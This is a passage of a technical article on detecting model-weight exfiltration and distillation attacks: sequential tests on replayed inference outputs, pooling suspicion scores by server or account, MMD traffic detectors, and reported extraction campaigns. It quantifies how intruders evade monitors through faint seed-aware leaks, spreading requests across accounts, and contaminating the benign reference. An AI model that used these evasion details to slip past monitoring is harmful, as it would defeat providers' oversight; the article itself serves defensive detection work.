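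The provider can cover a range of attack strengths by averaging the evidence from tests designed for several of them. Agrawal and colleagues show that a test covering arbitrarily faint attacks must take longer to detect some of them. For some attacks close to benign traffic, the delay is of order $\ln\ln(1/D)/D$, which grows slightly faster than $1/D$ as $D$ shrinks.

### Attacks that start midway

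Wald's test suits an attack that has been under way since monitoring began. The product shrinks while the server is uncompromised, and after 100,000 benign outputs in the example, its logarithm is about −125. An intruder who takes over the server at that point can send roughly 104,000 outputs before the test raises an alarm, because the logarithm must first return to zero.

E. S. Page's cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, fixes this by never letting the running total fall below zero:

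$$W_n = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right), \qquad \text{alarm when } W_n \ge h.$$

A server's total therefore stays near zero during benign traffic, however long it lasts, and starts to climb when an attack begins. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations, a change too small to see in a plot of the raw data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

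CUSUM keeps restarting from zero, so benign traffic is certain to trigger a false alarm eventually. The provider therefore sets the average time between false alarms, called the average run length, rather than the probability of ever raising one. Among rules with the same average run length, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay if $f_0$ and $f_1$ are known.

For a server that sends 100,000 responses a day, one false alarm a year means an average run length of 36.5 million responses. CUSUM then detects a rise of 0.05 after about 7,800 responses, or about two hours. A provider with 100 such servers would investigate about two false alarms a week.

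### What forgetting costs

A monitor that discards old evidence does much worse against a slow attacker. The table compares CUSUM with a rule that averages each block of 1,000 responses and then resets. Both give one false alarm a year on the same server. The CUSUM figures assume it is tuned to the exact strength of the attack and use approximations from *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026).

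| Rise in every score | Average delay, CUSUM | Average delay, separate blocks of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 1.4 days |
| 0.01 | 1.3 days | 100 days |
| 0.001 | 43 days | 320 days |

A rise of 0.01 in the mean score moves a block's average by only a third of a standard deviation, while the threshold is four standard deviations above the mean. The block rule therefore raises an alarm only when chance pushes a block's average the rest of the way. Longer blocks would help, but Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that the best window length depends on how far the attack shifts the distribution, which the provider does not know.

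CUSUM also discards all earlier evidence each time it resets to zero. Ramtin and colleagues study an attacker who knows the average run length $\gamma$ and makes the attack fainter as $\gamma$ increases. If $D$ is much larger than $1/\gamma$, the detection delay is about $\ln(\gamma D)/D$. If $D$ is about $1/\gamma$ or less, the delay is of the same order as $\gamma$, so an attack takes about as long to detect as a false alarm takes to occur.

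On the example server, $D = 1/\gamma$ corresponds to a rise of only 0.0002. CUSUM would raise an alarm after about five and a half months on average, compared with a year if there were no attack. Such an alarm is weak evidence, since alarms are only about twice as frequent with the attack as without it. Wald's test with a 1% lifetime limit on the false-alarm probability would take about 4.6 years to detect the same attack if it were present from the start, but an alarm would be stronger evidence of an attack.

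Slower attackers also leak more data, up to a point. If the leak per response is proportional to the rise in the scores, the total leak is proportional to the rise multiplied by the number of responses before the alarm. For CUSUM, this product is about 390 at a rise of 0.05, 1,300 at 0.01 and 4,300 at 0.001. It peaks at about 4,600 near a rise of 0.0005 and falls for smaller rises. Ramtin and colleagues' analysis implies that this peak grows as $\sqrt\gamma$, so a provider that accepts a quarter as many false alarms lets a patient attacker leak twice as much. This is the square-root law with the average run length $\gamma$ in place of the number of outputs.

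### An e-process for replayed responses

Wald's test and CUSUM both need exact formulas for benign and malicious scores, which no provider has. An e-process, the running version of an e-value, only needs to have an average of at most 1 under benign traffic, no matter when the provider stops to look. Wald's product is one example. Ville's inequality holds for every e-process, so an alarm raised when one reaches $1/\alpha$ has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$. Conversely, every test with such a lifetime limit is equivalent to some e-process crossing a threshold, as Ramdas explains in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026).

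Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built an e-process for the replay of served responses. It needs no formula for the size of rounding errors.

#### Seven events for each response

At each position, the replay gives the prescribed token and the seeded margin, which is the gap between the two highest sums of logit and noise. The margin in the earlier example with "lay" and "sat" was 0.05, small enough that rounding could reverse their order.

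The monitor checks each response for seven events. Event $m$ occurs ($A_m = 1$) if the response contains at least one token mismatch at a position where the seeded margin is $b_m$ or more. Otherwise, $A_m = 0$. The lowest threshold is zero, so the first event occurs if there is any mismatch. The other six thresholds come from fixed percentiles computed on 125 benign responses. On Qwen3-32B, the seven thresholds were 0, 0.05, 0.11, 0.23, 0.46, 1.02 and 2.21.

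The events are nested, so a mismatch at a margin of 0.3 on that model triggers the four lowest events but not the other three. An attack that causes many narrow mismatches shows up in the low events, and one that causes a few wide ones shows up in the high events.

#### An upper bound on the benign rate

The provider next needs to know how often each event occurs in honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues count the events in another 125 benign responses. The observed share could be too low by luck, and every later calculation would then exaggerate the evidence. They therefore use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. If $k$ of $n$ responses trigger an event, the bound is the rate $q$ at which a count of $k$ or fewer would be a very unlikely result:

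$$\sum_{r=0}^{k}\binom{n}{r}q^r(1-q)^{n-r}=\frac{\gamma}{7}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is an error allowance, not the average run length. It is set to 0.5% and split equally among the seven events, so the chance that any of the seven bounds is too low is at most 0.5%.

With only 125 calibration responses, the upper bounds on event rates are loose. If three responses trigger an event, the observed rate is 2.4%, but the bound is about 10%. An event that never occurs in calibration still has a bound of 5.6%, so an intruder could trigger it in one out of 20 responses indefinitely without adding to the expected evidence.

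#### Betting on the next response

The evidence for each event starts at 1. After every response, the monitor multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(A-q),$$

where $\lambda$ is zero or positive and the monitor sets it before the response arrives. The factor is the result of a bet that the event will occur. If it does, the evidence grows by a factor of $1+\lambda(1-q)$, and if not, it shrinks to $1-\lambda q$ of its former value. When the true benign rate is $q$ or lower, the average factor is at most 1, so the bet is never favourable under benign traffic.

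Any such $\lambda$ keeps the false-alarm guarantee, but a good choice detects attacks sooner. If the event occurs at rate $r$ during an attack, the evidence grows fastest with

$$\lambda=\frac{r-q}{q(1-q)}.$$

Since $r$ is unknown, the monitor estimates it from earlier responses. The estimate before response $j$ is the number of earlier events plus one half, all divided by $j$, which keeps a single early event from pushing it to an extreme. If the estimate is below $q$, $\lambda$ is zero and the evidence does not change. Capping $\lambda$ at $0.5/q$ ensures that one response can never reduce the evidence by more than half.

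Suppose $q=0.10$ and the attack triggers the event in 30% of responses. The best value is $\lambda = 0.20/0.09 = 2.22$. An event multiplies the evidence by 3.0, and a response without one multiplies it by 0.78. The average growth in the logarithm is

$$0.3\ln 3.0+0.7\ln 0.78\approx 0.154$$

per response. Reaching 200, whose logarithm is 5.3, therefore takes about 35 responses. The factors 3.0 and 0.78 are the likelihood ratios $0.30/0.10$ and $0.70/0.90$, so with the best $\lambda$ the update is the same as Wald's test.

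In practice the monitor needs somewhat longer because it has to learn the rate. It starts with an estimate of 0.5, so its first bets are large. If the first four responses contain no event, the evidence falls to 0.42 before the estimate drops to 0.10 and the betting stops. If an attack follows, the monitor needs about six extra responses to make up the loss.

Calibrating on more data would help much more than improving the betting rule. If the provider used 12,500 responses instead of 125 and again observed a rate of 2.4%, the bound would fall from about 10% to 2.9%. The same attack would then reach 200 in about 11 responses instead of 35.

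#### Combining the seven events

The monitor averages the evidence from the seven events and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If only one event contributes, its evidence has to reach 1,400, which in the example takes about 47 responses instead of 35.

The average is an e-process, so by Ville's inequality benign traffic has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching the threshold. Adding the 0.5% chance that a calibration bound is too low brings the limit on the lifetime false-alarm probability to 1%.

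### Seed-blind and seed-aware intruders

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the e-process against a seed-blind intruder and a seed-aware one. The seed-blind intruder sees the model's logits but not the seeded noise, so it cannot tell which token the replay will prescribe or how close the decision was. Some of its mismatches therefore occur where the prescribed token won by a wide margin, which is rare on honest servers. The seed-aware intruder also knows the seed and deviates only at near-ties. Both tests assume an accomplice who receives the probabilities of the leading tokens along with the text. Some commercial interfaces do not provide these probabilities, which would stop these two intruders but not every possible one.

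The experiment used prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, 250 for calibration and another 250 for testing on each of four open-weight models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran the test prompts with and without an attack, then drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each setting. The seed-aware intruder had three settings, ranging from most to least cautious.

| Model | Seed-blind: bits per token | Seed-blind: median responses to alarm | Seed-aware: bits per token (share of streams caught) |
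|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0.0069 (0%), 0.0182 (46%), 0.0357 (100%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 0.0103 (6%), 0.0258 (100%), 0.0474 (100%) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0.0096 (0%), 0.0238 (0%), 0.0464 (2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0.0068 (0%), 0.0165 (0%), 0.0304 (0%) |

The e-process flagged every seed-blind stream and no benign streams. The two intruders differ partly because the seed-blind one leaked at least twice as fast on every model. The seed-blind rates are also estimates of what the channel could ideally carry, while the table's seed-aware rates count the positions that carried a bit.

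Detection of the seed-aware intruder depended as much on the model as on the leak rate. The monitor caught every stream on Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at the higher rate of 0.0304. Honest mismatches are more common on the two mixture-of-experts models, including at wide margins, which raises the calibration bounds. For example, if 75% of calibration responses trigger an event, the bound for that event is about 86%. Because $\lambda$ is capped, even an attack that triggered the event on every response could then increase the evidence by at most 8% per response, and a single response without the event would halve it.

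If the alarm came after 85 responses on Qwen3-32B, roughly 1,000 bits would already have leaked, enough for several cryptographic keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that limiting leaks to this rate could delay the theft of a whole model but would not protect small secrets. They plan to replace the yes-or-no events with the likelihood score so that evidence builds faster.

The 1,000 streams are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all the streams for one setting were drawn with replacement from the same 250 responses. They show that the order of the responses hardly matters, not that 1,000 separate attacks would fail. The benign streams are each only 250 responses long, so they cannot confirm a 1% lifetime limit on false alarms. The theorem supports that limit, and the test shows only that no serious failure occurred. In the original order, the largest benign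 log-evidence was 0.15, far below the 5.3 needed for an alarm.

The comparison with the token classifier of Rinberg and colleagues needs similar caution, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose its alarm policy themselves. On Llama-3.2-3B, alarming at the first dangerous token flagged 98% of benign streams but only 63% of streams from the most cautious seed-aware intruder, so nobody would deploy this policy. A fairer comparison would have used the same classifier with a calibrated count of suspicious tokens, which the experiment did not include.

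### Restarting the evidence with e-detectors

In the experiment, every attack began with the first response. A real server would probably be honest for a while first, and the e-process handles that case poorly. Setting $\lambda$ to zero prevents a long decline like that of Wald's product, but the estimated event rate still averages over all responses since monitoring began, including the honest ones.

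The event with a calibration bound of 10% has a true benign rate of 2.4% and a rate of 30% during an attack. After 100,000 honest responses, the intruder can send about 38,000 responses before the event's overall rate exceeds 10%. Until then, the monitor places no bets on that event, so the evidence does not grow.

An e-detector solves the problem by starting a new e-process at every response. Shin and colleagues introduced two versions, one that adds up all the running e-processes and one that takes the largest. If every e-process uses the same factor $L_n$ for response $n$, the provider does not have to store them separately:

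$$M_n^{\text{sum}}=L_n\,(M_{n-1}^{\text{sum}}+1), \qquad M_n^{\text{max}}=L_n\max(M_{n-1}^{\text{max}},1).$$

If the factors are likelihood ratios, the first formula (the sum) is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, and the second (the maximum) is CUSUM on a different scale. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the benign distribution is not known exactly, because at the same threshold it always raises an alarm at least as early as the maximum. Learning $\lambda$ separately for each starting point takes more storage, which the provider can avoid by running a few fixed values of $\lambda$ and averaging the results.

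In the gambling picture, the provider bets another dollar at each response. After $n$ benign responses the average total is at most $n$, so a threshold of $b$ gives an average run length of at least $b$ responses. Like CUSUM, an e-detector can eventually raise a false alarm, but it does not need an exact model of the scores. Shin and colleagues demonstrated an e-detector on eight seasons of a basketball team's results, assuming only that no game's point difference would exceed 80. It detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

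A guarantee on the average run length alone is loose. A rule that raises a false alarm on the first day half the time and otherwise waits two years has an average run length of about a year, but no provider would want it. Ramdas proves that e-detectors cannot behave this way, because the probability of a false alarm within the first $t$ responses is at most $t/b$. With a threshold that guarantees an average of at least a year, the chance of a false alarm in the first week is below 2%.

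Shin and colleagues note that restarting is compatible with a lifetime limit if the provider gives each new e-process a starting value below 1 and the starting values add up to at most 1. Later e-processes then start lower, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time at which the attack begins. If the starting values shrink in proportion to $1/k^2$, an attack that starts after 100,000 honest responses needs about 190 responses to reach 200 in the example, once the monitor has learned a good $\lambda$. The original e-process would need more than 38,000 responses from the start of the attack before it even began to react. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues cite e-detectors but did not test one on replayed responses.

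### When benign traffic changes

All of these guarantees depend on the calibration bounds remaining true. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues explicitly assume that future traffic will have the same distribution of prompts as the calibration traffic and will run on the same model, hardware and serving software. This assumption is the weakest part of the method, because a commercial service changes all the time.

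Longer responses alone could break the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose 75% of responses contain a mismatch during calibration, and users later ask for answers twice as long. If the two halves of each answer behave independently, about 94% of responses will contain a mismatch, well above the bound of 86%. Honest traffic would then add to the evidence of an attack, and the e-process could reach its threshold after a few hundred responses, which a server that sends 100,000 a day would produce in minutes.

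Changing hardware can have the same effect, as Karvonen and colleagues showed in a test with an older GPU. An e-process cannot distinguish such a change from an intruder because it measures only whether events have become more frequent than during calibration.

The provider can recalibrate after every known change and calibrate separately for different kinds of prompt. But each calibration needs its own period of trusted traffic and has its own 1% false-alarm limit, so with monthly recalibration the limits add up to 12% a year. Changes the provider doesn't notice, such as a shift in what users ask for, are harder to deal with.

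## Choosing which outputs to pool: one user, one server or many accounts

A provider also has to decide whose outputs go into each window, and a poor choice can hide an attack that would otherwise be obvious. Suppose an attack raises the suspicion scores of 1,000 responses by 0.3 standard deviations each, for a total shift of 300. If the provider averages a window of $n$ independent scores that includes all 1,000, chance moves their sum by about $\sqrt n$, so

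$$z=\frac{\text{total shift}}{\sqrt n}=\frac{300}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the provider pools only the attacker's 1,000 responses, the z-value is 9.5 and the provider will practically always catch the attack. If the same responses sit among 10,000 from one server, the z-value is 3.0, and the provider catches the attack about 75% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate. Among a million responses from the whole service, the z-value is 0.3 and the detection rate is about 2%.

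A window can also be too small. If the attacker divides the 1,000 responses among 50 accounts, each account has 20 of them and a z-value of only 1.3. Both kinds of loss fit into one formula. Call the share of the attacker's responses that fall in the window its coverage, and the share of the window that belongs to the attacker its purity. Then

$$z = z_{\max}\sqrt{\text{coverage}\times\text{purity}},$$

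where $z_{\max}$ is the z-value of the ideal window, 9.5 in this example. Missing half of the attacker's responses costs exactly as much as doubling the window with innocent ones, and either reduces the z-value to 6.7. A rough grouping can therefore be good enough. A window that makes both mistakes at once still has a z-value of 4.7.

### Matching the unit to the leak

An intruder on an inference server alters that server's responses, whichever customers they go to. Suppose a provider spreads requests evenly over 100 servers, and one compromised server raises the scores of all its 100,000 daily responses by 0.3. That server's window has a z-value of 95. A customer who received 700 responses that day got about seven of them from the compromised server, so the z-value for that customer's window is only 0.08. Replay scores should therefore be pooled by server.

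The exception is an intruder who alters only the responses to an accomplice. If the accomplice sends 1,000 of the server's 100,000 requests, the server's z-value drops to 0.95, and it is better to pool only the outputs that server sent to that account, which have a z-value of 9.5. With 100 servers and 100,000 accounts, there are 10 million server-account pairs, which raises the threshold for a 1% overall false-alarm rate to about 6.0. The attack still exceeds this threshold unless the accomplice divides the requests among many accounts.

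Pooling by server can also be too narrow. Rinberg and colleagues describe an adversary who compromises 10,000 servers and has each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, which is 100 megabytes for a one-terabyte model. If each server had a z-value of 0.5, none would stand out, but their combined z-value would be 50. As before, a software update could produce the same shift.

An outside attacker can extract training text or distil the model without compromising any server. The load balancer spreads the attacker's requests across all the machines, and replaying them reveals no discrepancies in the answers. The provider therefore has to score the content of the queries or responses and pool those scores by account or group of accounts.

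### Watching many servers at once

A provider with 100 servers gets 100 z-values a day. It can add them up or look only at the largest, just as it can use the mean or the maximum when pooling single responses. Statisticians call this problem monitoring many data streams, where a change may affect any subset of the streams.

Yajun Mei's *Efficient Scalable Schemes for Monitoring a Large Number of Data Streams* (2010) adds up the CUSUM totals of all the streams and raises an alarm when the sum is high enough. If each server is a stream, it has to report only one number. Mei proved that, as the permitted false-alarm rate shrinks, the detection delay approaches the shortest possible for every combination of affected streams. With a finite number of observations, however, the noise in the totals of 99 unaffected servers can hide the evidence from one affected server.

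Yao Xie and David Siegmund's *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection* (2013) reduces that noise by guessing the fraction $p_0$ of streams that the change affects. Applied to one day's z-values, their statistic is

$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\!\left(1-p_0+p_0\,e^{\max(z_k,\,0)^2/2}\right).$$

If $p_0$ is 10%, a server with a z-value of 1 adds only 0.06 to this sum, while a server with a z-value of 4 adds 5.7. The table gives approximate detection rates for 100 independent servers, with a daily false-alarm rate of 1% for the whole service.

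| Servers compromised | Sum of z-values | Largest z-value | Xie–Siegmund, $p_0=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with a z-value of 5 | 3% | 90% | 80% |
| 10, with z-values of 2 | 37% | 35% | 80% |
| All 100, with z-values of 0.5 | over 99% | 6% | 65% |

The sum and the maximum together cover the extreme cases, but both are poor at catching an intruder who has compromised ten servers, so a provider that already runs both has good reason to add the third rule.

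### Testing thousands of accounts

Accounts are far more numerous than servers, and the provider wants a list of suspects rather than a single alarm. A 1% false-alarm rate per account would flag far too many innocent users, as the earlier example of colluding accounts showed. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false-discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of innocent accounts among those flagged. Their procedure sorts the p-values of all $m$ accounts from smallest to largest. For a target rate $q$, it finds the largest $k$ for which

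$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{qk}{m}$$

and flags the $k$ accounts with the smallest p-values. Their original proof assumes that the accounts' p-values are independent.

With 100,000 accounts and a target of 10%, a lone suspect needs a p-value of one in a million, or a z-value of about 4.75, to be flagged. If 50 accounts look suspicious, each needs a p-value of only one in 20,000, or a z-value of about 3.9. The accounts in a large campaign therefore make each other easier to flag. If each of 50 colluding accounts had a z-value of 6, the procedure would find nearly all of them, and about one flagged account in ten would be innocent.

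The procedure fails when every account leaves too little evidence. If each of the 50 accounts had a z-value of 1.3, it would usually flag none of them, even though their pooled z-value would be 9.5.

The provider can't find the group by trying every combination. There are about $10^{185}$ ways to choose 50 accounts from 100,000, and with so many tries, a group would need a z-value of about 29 to rule out chance. If the provider instead uses payment records and network addresses to pick 10,000 candidate groups, the threshold for a 1% overall false-alarm rate is about 4.75, and the real group is far above it. This metadata is useful even if it doesn't prove collusion, because it can make the list of candidates short enough to test.

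The provider should choose candidate groups using information separate from the scores. If it groups accounts because their queries look alike, and then tests whether their queries look alike, innocent groups will seem suspicious too. To use such groups, it would have to calibrate the test on groups it formed the same way from benign traffic.

### From single accounts to windows of traffic

Early detectors of model extraction analyzed each account separately. PRADA (2019), designed for image classifiers, measures the distance between each new query and the nearest earlier one from the same account. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. They depart from it when an attacker makes queries by altering earlier ones. SEAT (2021) counts pairs of suspiciously similar images from an account.

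PRADA and SEAT both worked very well on images and badly on text. PRADA had originally caught every attack without a false alarm. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) reran both detectors on language-model queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams, so its alarms did not help tell the two apart. SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attacking ones. An attacker on a language model can use natural sentences, which need not be near-copies of each other.

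Liu and colleagues analyzed traffic windows instead of accounts. A traffic window is a batch of queries that may come from one user, a group of users or the whole service. Their detector tests whether the batch as a whole has the same distribution as past benign traffic, without scoring individual queries.

#### Maximum mean discrepancy

A sentence encoder first turns each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings end up close together. The detector then measures the similarity of two embeddings $x$ and $y$ with a function called a kernel,

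$$k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2h^2},$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly it falls. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the average similarity within each of two batches to the average similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k(\text{incoming},\text{incoming})+\bar k(\text{benign},\text{benign})-2\,\bar k(\text{incoming},\text{benign}).$$

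Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gets its name from an equivalent definition. It is the largest difference between a function's mean over one batch and its mean over the other, across a certain class of smooth functions.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 between two attack queries, 0.30 between two benign queries, and 0.25 between an attack query and a benign one. The expected squared MMD between a window of pure attack traffic and a benign window is $0.40+0.30-0.50=0.20$. Between two benign windows it is zero. If attack queries make up a fraction $\rho$ of the window, the expected value is $\rho^2$ times the pure-attack value, which is 0.002 at a 10% share and 0.0005 at 5%.

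To reduce noise, Liu and colleagues average over four bandwidths and over 20 comparisons with different batches of benign queries. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 single comparisons between pairs of benign batches. With only one comparison per window, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%, close to the 5% this threshold implies. An average of 20 comparisons varies less than a single one, so its false-alarm rate should be below 5%.

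#### Detection at different attacker shares

The experiment paired attack queries with normal ones in fourteen combinations. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods, which use medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, or text derived from Wikipedia. For each combination and each of three random seeds, Liu and colleagues tested 50 benign windows and 50 windows at each attacker share, with 1,500 queries per window. They adapted the older detectors to the same windows and embeddings. The Mahalanobis detector, one of the older ones, scores each query by its distance from the centre of benign traffic and averages the scores.

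| Attacker's share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | SEAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 31.7% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 64.5% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 93.2% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector caught more attacks than MMD at a 5% share, but it also flagged one benign window in seven. For a service with 10 million queries a day, which would fill about 6,700 windows, that rate would produce nearly 950 false alarms a day. MMD's rate of 0.3% would produce about 20.

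In a smaller set of tests on five of the fourteen combinations, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised MMD's detection rate from 1.2% to 74.4% at a 5% attacker share, and from 4.8% to 93.6% at a 10% share. This fits the dilution arithmetic. The expected score grows with $\rho^2$ and the benign noise shrinks with $1/n$, so detection depends on $\rho^2 n$. If an attacker halves their share of the traffic, the provider needs a window four times as large to detect them equally well.

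By that rule, detecting a 0.5% share as reliably as a 5% share in 1,500 queries would take a window of 150,000 queries, and a 0.05% share would take 15 million. Ordinary changes in what people ask can easily hide differences that small, and Khilar found that benign chat traffic drifts enough to break a fixed threshold. A provider can't keep enlarging the window, so to catch small campaigns it has to choose windows in which the attacker's share is larger.

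The results probably overstate how well the method works. In most of the combinations, the normal queries came from a single research dataset, such as film reviews or news articles, while the attacker's came from a different source. Real traffic to a general chatbot is much more varied, so a shift in topic is weaker evidence of an attack. A customer who launches a new medical app could also change the distribution of queries without extracting anything. The false-alarm estimate is based on 2,100 benign windows, about six of which caused an alarm. The windows were random draws from fixed datasets rather than successive days of a live service.

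The adapted SEAT detector's average detection rate rose from 33.9% to 78.2% when it flagged unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 7% to 13%. Extraction traffic can be more uniform or more varied than benign traffic, so a provider that flags only high scores or only low ones may miss it.

#### Attackers who choose less suspicious queries

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to keep the MMD low while attacking a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One version penalised queries that would increase the MMD, and another chose queries close to what the detector accepts as benign. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% for the original attack to 70% and 78%. At a share of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window.

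Evasion also lowered the stolen copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%, on a task where guessing would get roughly half the answers right. The attacker therefore lost more than a third of the copy's advantage over guessing in exchange for a modest reduction in risk. But this was one small classification task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search a larger pool of queries or paraphrase them. Someone distilling a general chatbot also has far more freedom in choosing queries, because almost any realistic question produces a useful answer.

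#### When the benign reference contains attacks

Liu and colleagues also mixed attack queries into the past traffic that the detector treats as benign, and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack queries in the reference | False alarms | Detection at 5% share | Detection at 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

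When attack traffic made up 10% of the reference, the detector flagged nearly all clean windows and none of those in which the attacker had a 10% share. It was working as designed, because only the windows with a 10% share matched the reference exactly. Windows of pure attack traffic remained detectable throughout.

A campaign that has run for months is likely to be in the historical data the provider uses as a reference. An attacker who keeps a steady share of the traffic would be hardest to detect by comparison with that data, and if they stopped, the monitor might start flagging innocent customers. Liu and colleagues recommend building the reference from trusted users and controlling how new traffic enters it.

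### Campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

Reports from AI companies suggest that real extractors rarely use only a few accounts. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI developers. Many of the accounts belonged to commercial proxy services, which resell access to models in countries where the provider doesn't offer it. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

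Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The report gives enough detail on four of the companies to estimate how busy each account was.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
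|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Peak day | About 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day fills a 1,500-query window in less than two days. An account that sends six a day takes more than two weeks to fill even a 100-query window, and its volume looks like a regular user's. A limit on requests per account would have caught only some of this traffic.

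The content of the requests differed just as much. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and such repetition is easy to spot once the requests are pooled. Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers. Because those requests came from real people with real tasks, a test like MMD, which checks only whether queries resemble benign ones, has little to detect, and the provider would have to rely on other evidence.

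Other companies and governments have made similar claims. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, less than a hundredth of the number in Anthropic's February report. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). This joint advisory names six companies and puts the total at billions of tokens since late 2024.

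According to the advisory, the accused companies deliberately spread their requests over several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch automatically when one route is blocked. Each provider then sees only part of the campaign, whatever window it chooses. If four providers each saw a quarter of the requests, and each isolated its part perfectly, each would have half the z-value that they could reach together. The agencies therefore advise companies to compare activity across providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share information about distillation attempts, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

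### Linking accounts by metadata

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

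Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the joint advisory recommends looking for. They include accounts that run day and night without the pauses a person would take, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately, sudden changes in identifying metadata, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. Most of these signs can be checked on a single account, but coordination can only be checked across a group.

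A provider can link any two accounts that share a payment card, an address or an unusual schedule, then treat each connected cluster as a candidate group for pooling suspicion scores. But thousands of unrelated people may share the network address of a university or a VPN, and linking them all to a few attackers lowers the window's purity. Disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, all of which Anthropic says Alibaba used, remove links and lower the window's coverage. According to the advisory, some resellers also strip user metadata automatically.

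A cluster may not correspond to one attacker either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Proxy services also used keys stolen from legitimate businesses, so an attacker's requests could come from an honest customer's account. For these reasons, Anthropic says it now tries to attribute activity to an organisation before acting, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. When it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity.

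### How far to trust the reports

These reports come from the companies themselves, which compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic also used its February findings to argue for the export controls on advanced chips that it has long supported. Anthropic's totals depend on which accounts it managed to link. Eastland reports that in an earlier letter to US officials, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between April and June. The September figure is five times as large. The traffic may have grown, or Anthropic may have linked more of it to Alibaba afterwards. The two periods overlap, so the totals shouldn't be added together.

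The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had no comment on the letter. CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot about the February claims, and *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) quotes no reply from any of them. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the joint advisory by calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The article also objects that the advisory offered no evidence. In July, outside researchers had made a similar complaint about US claims concerning Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

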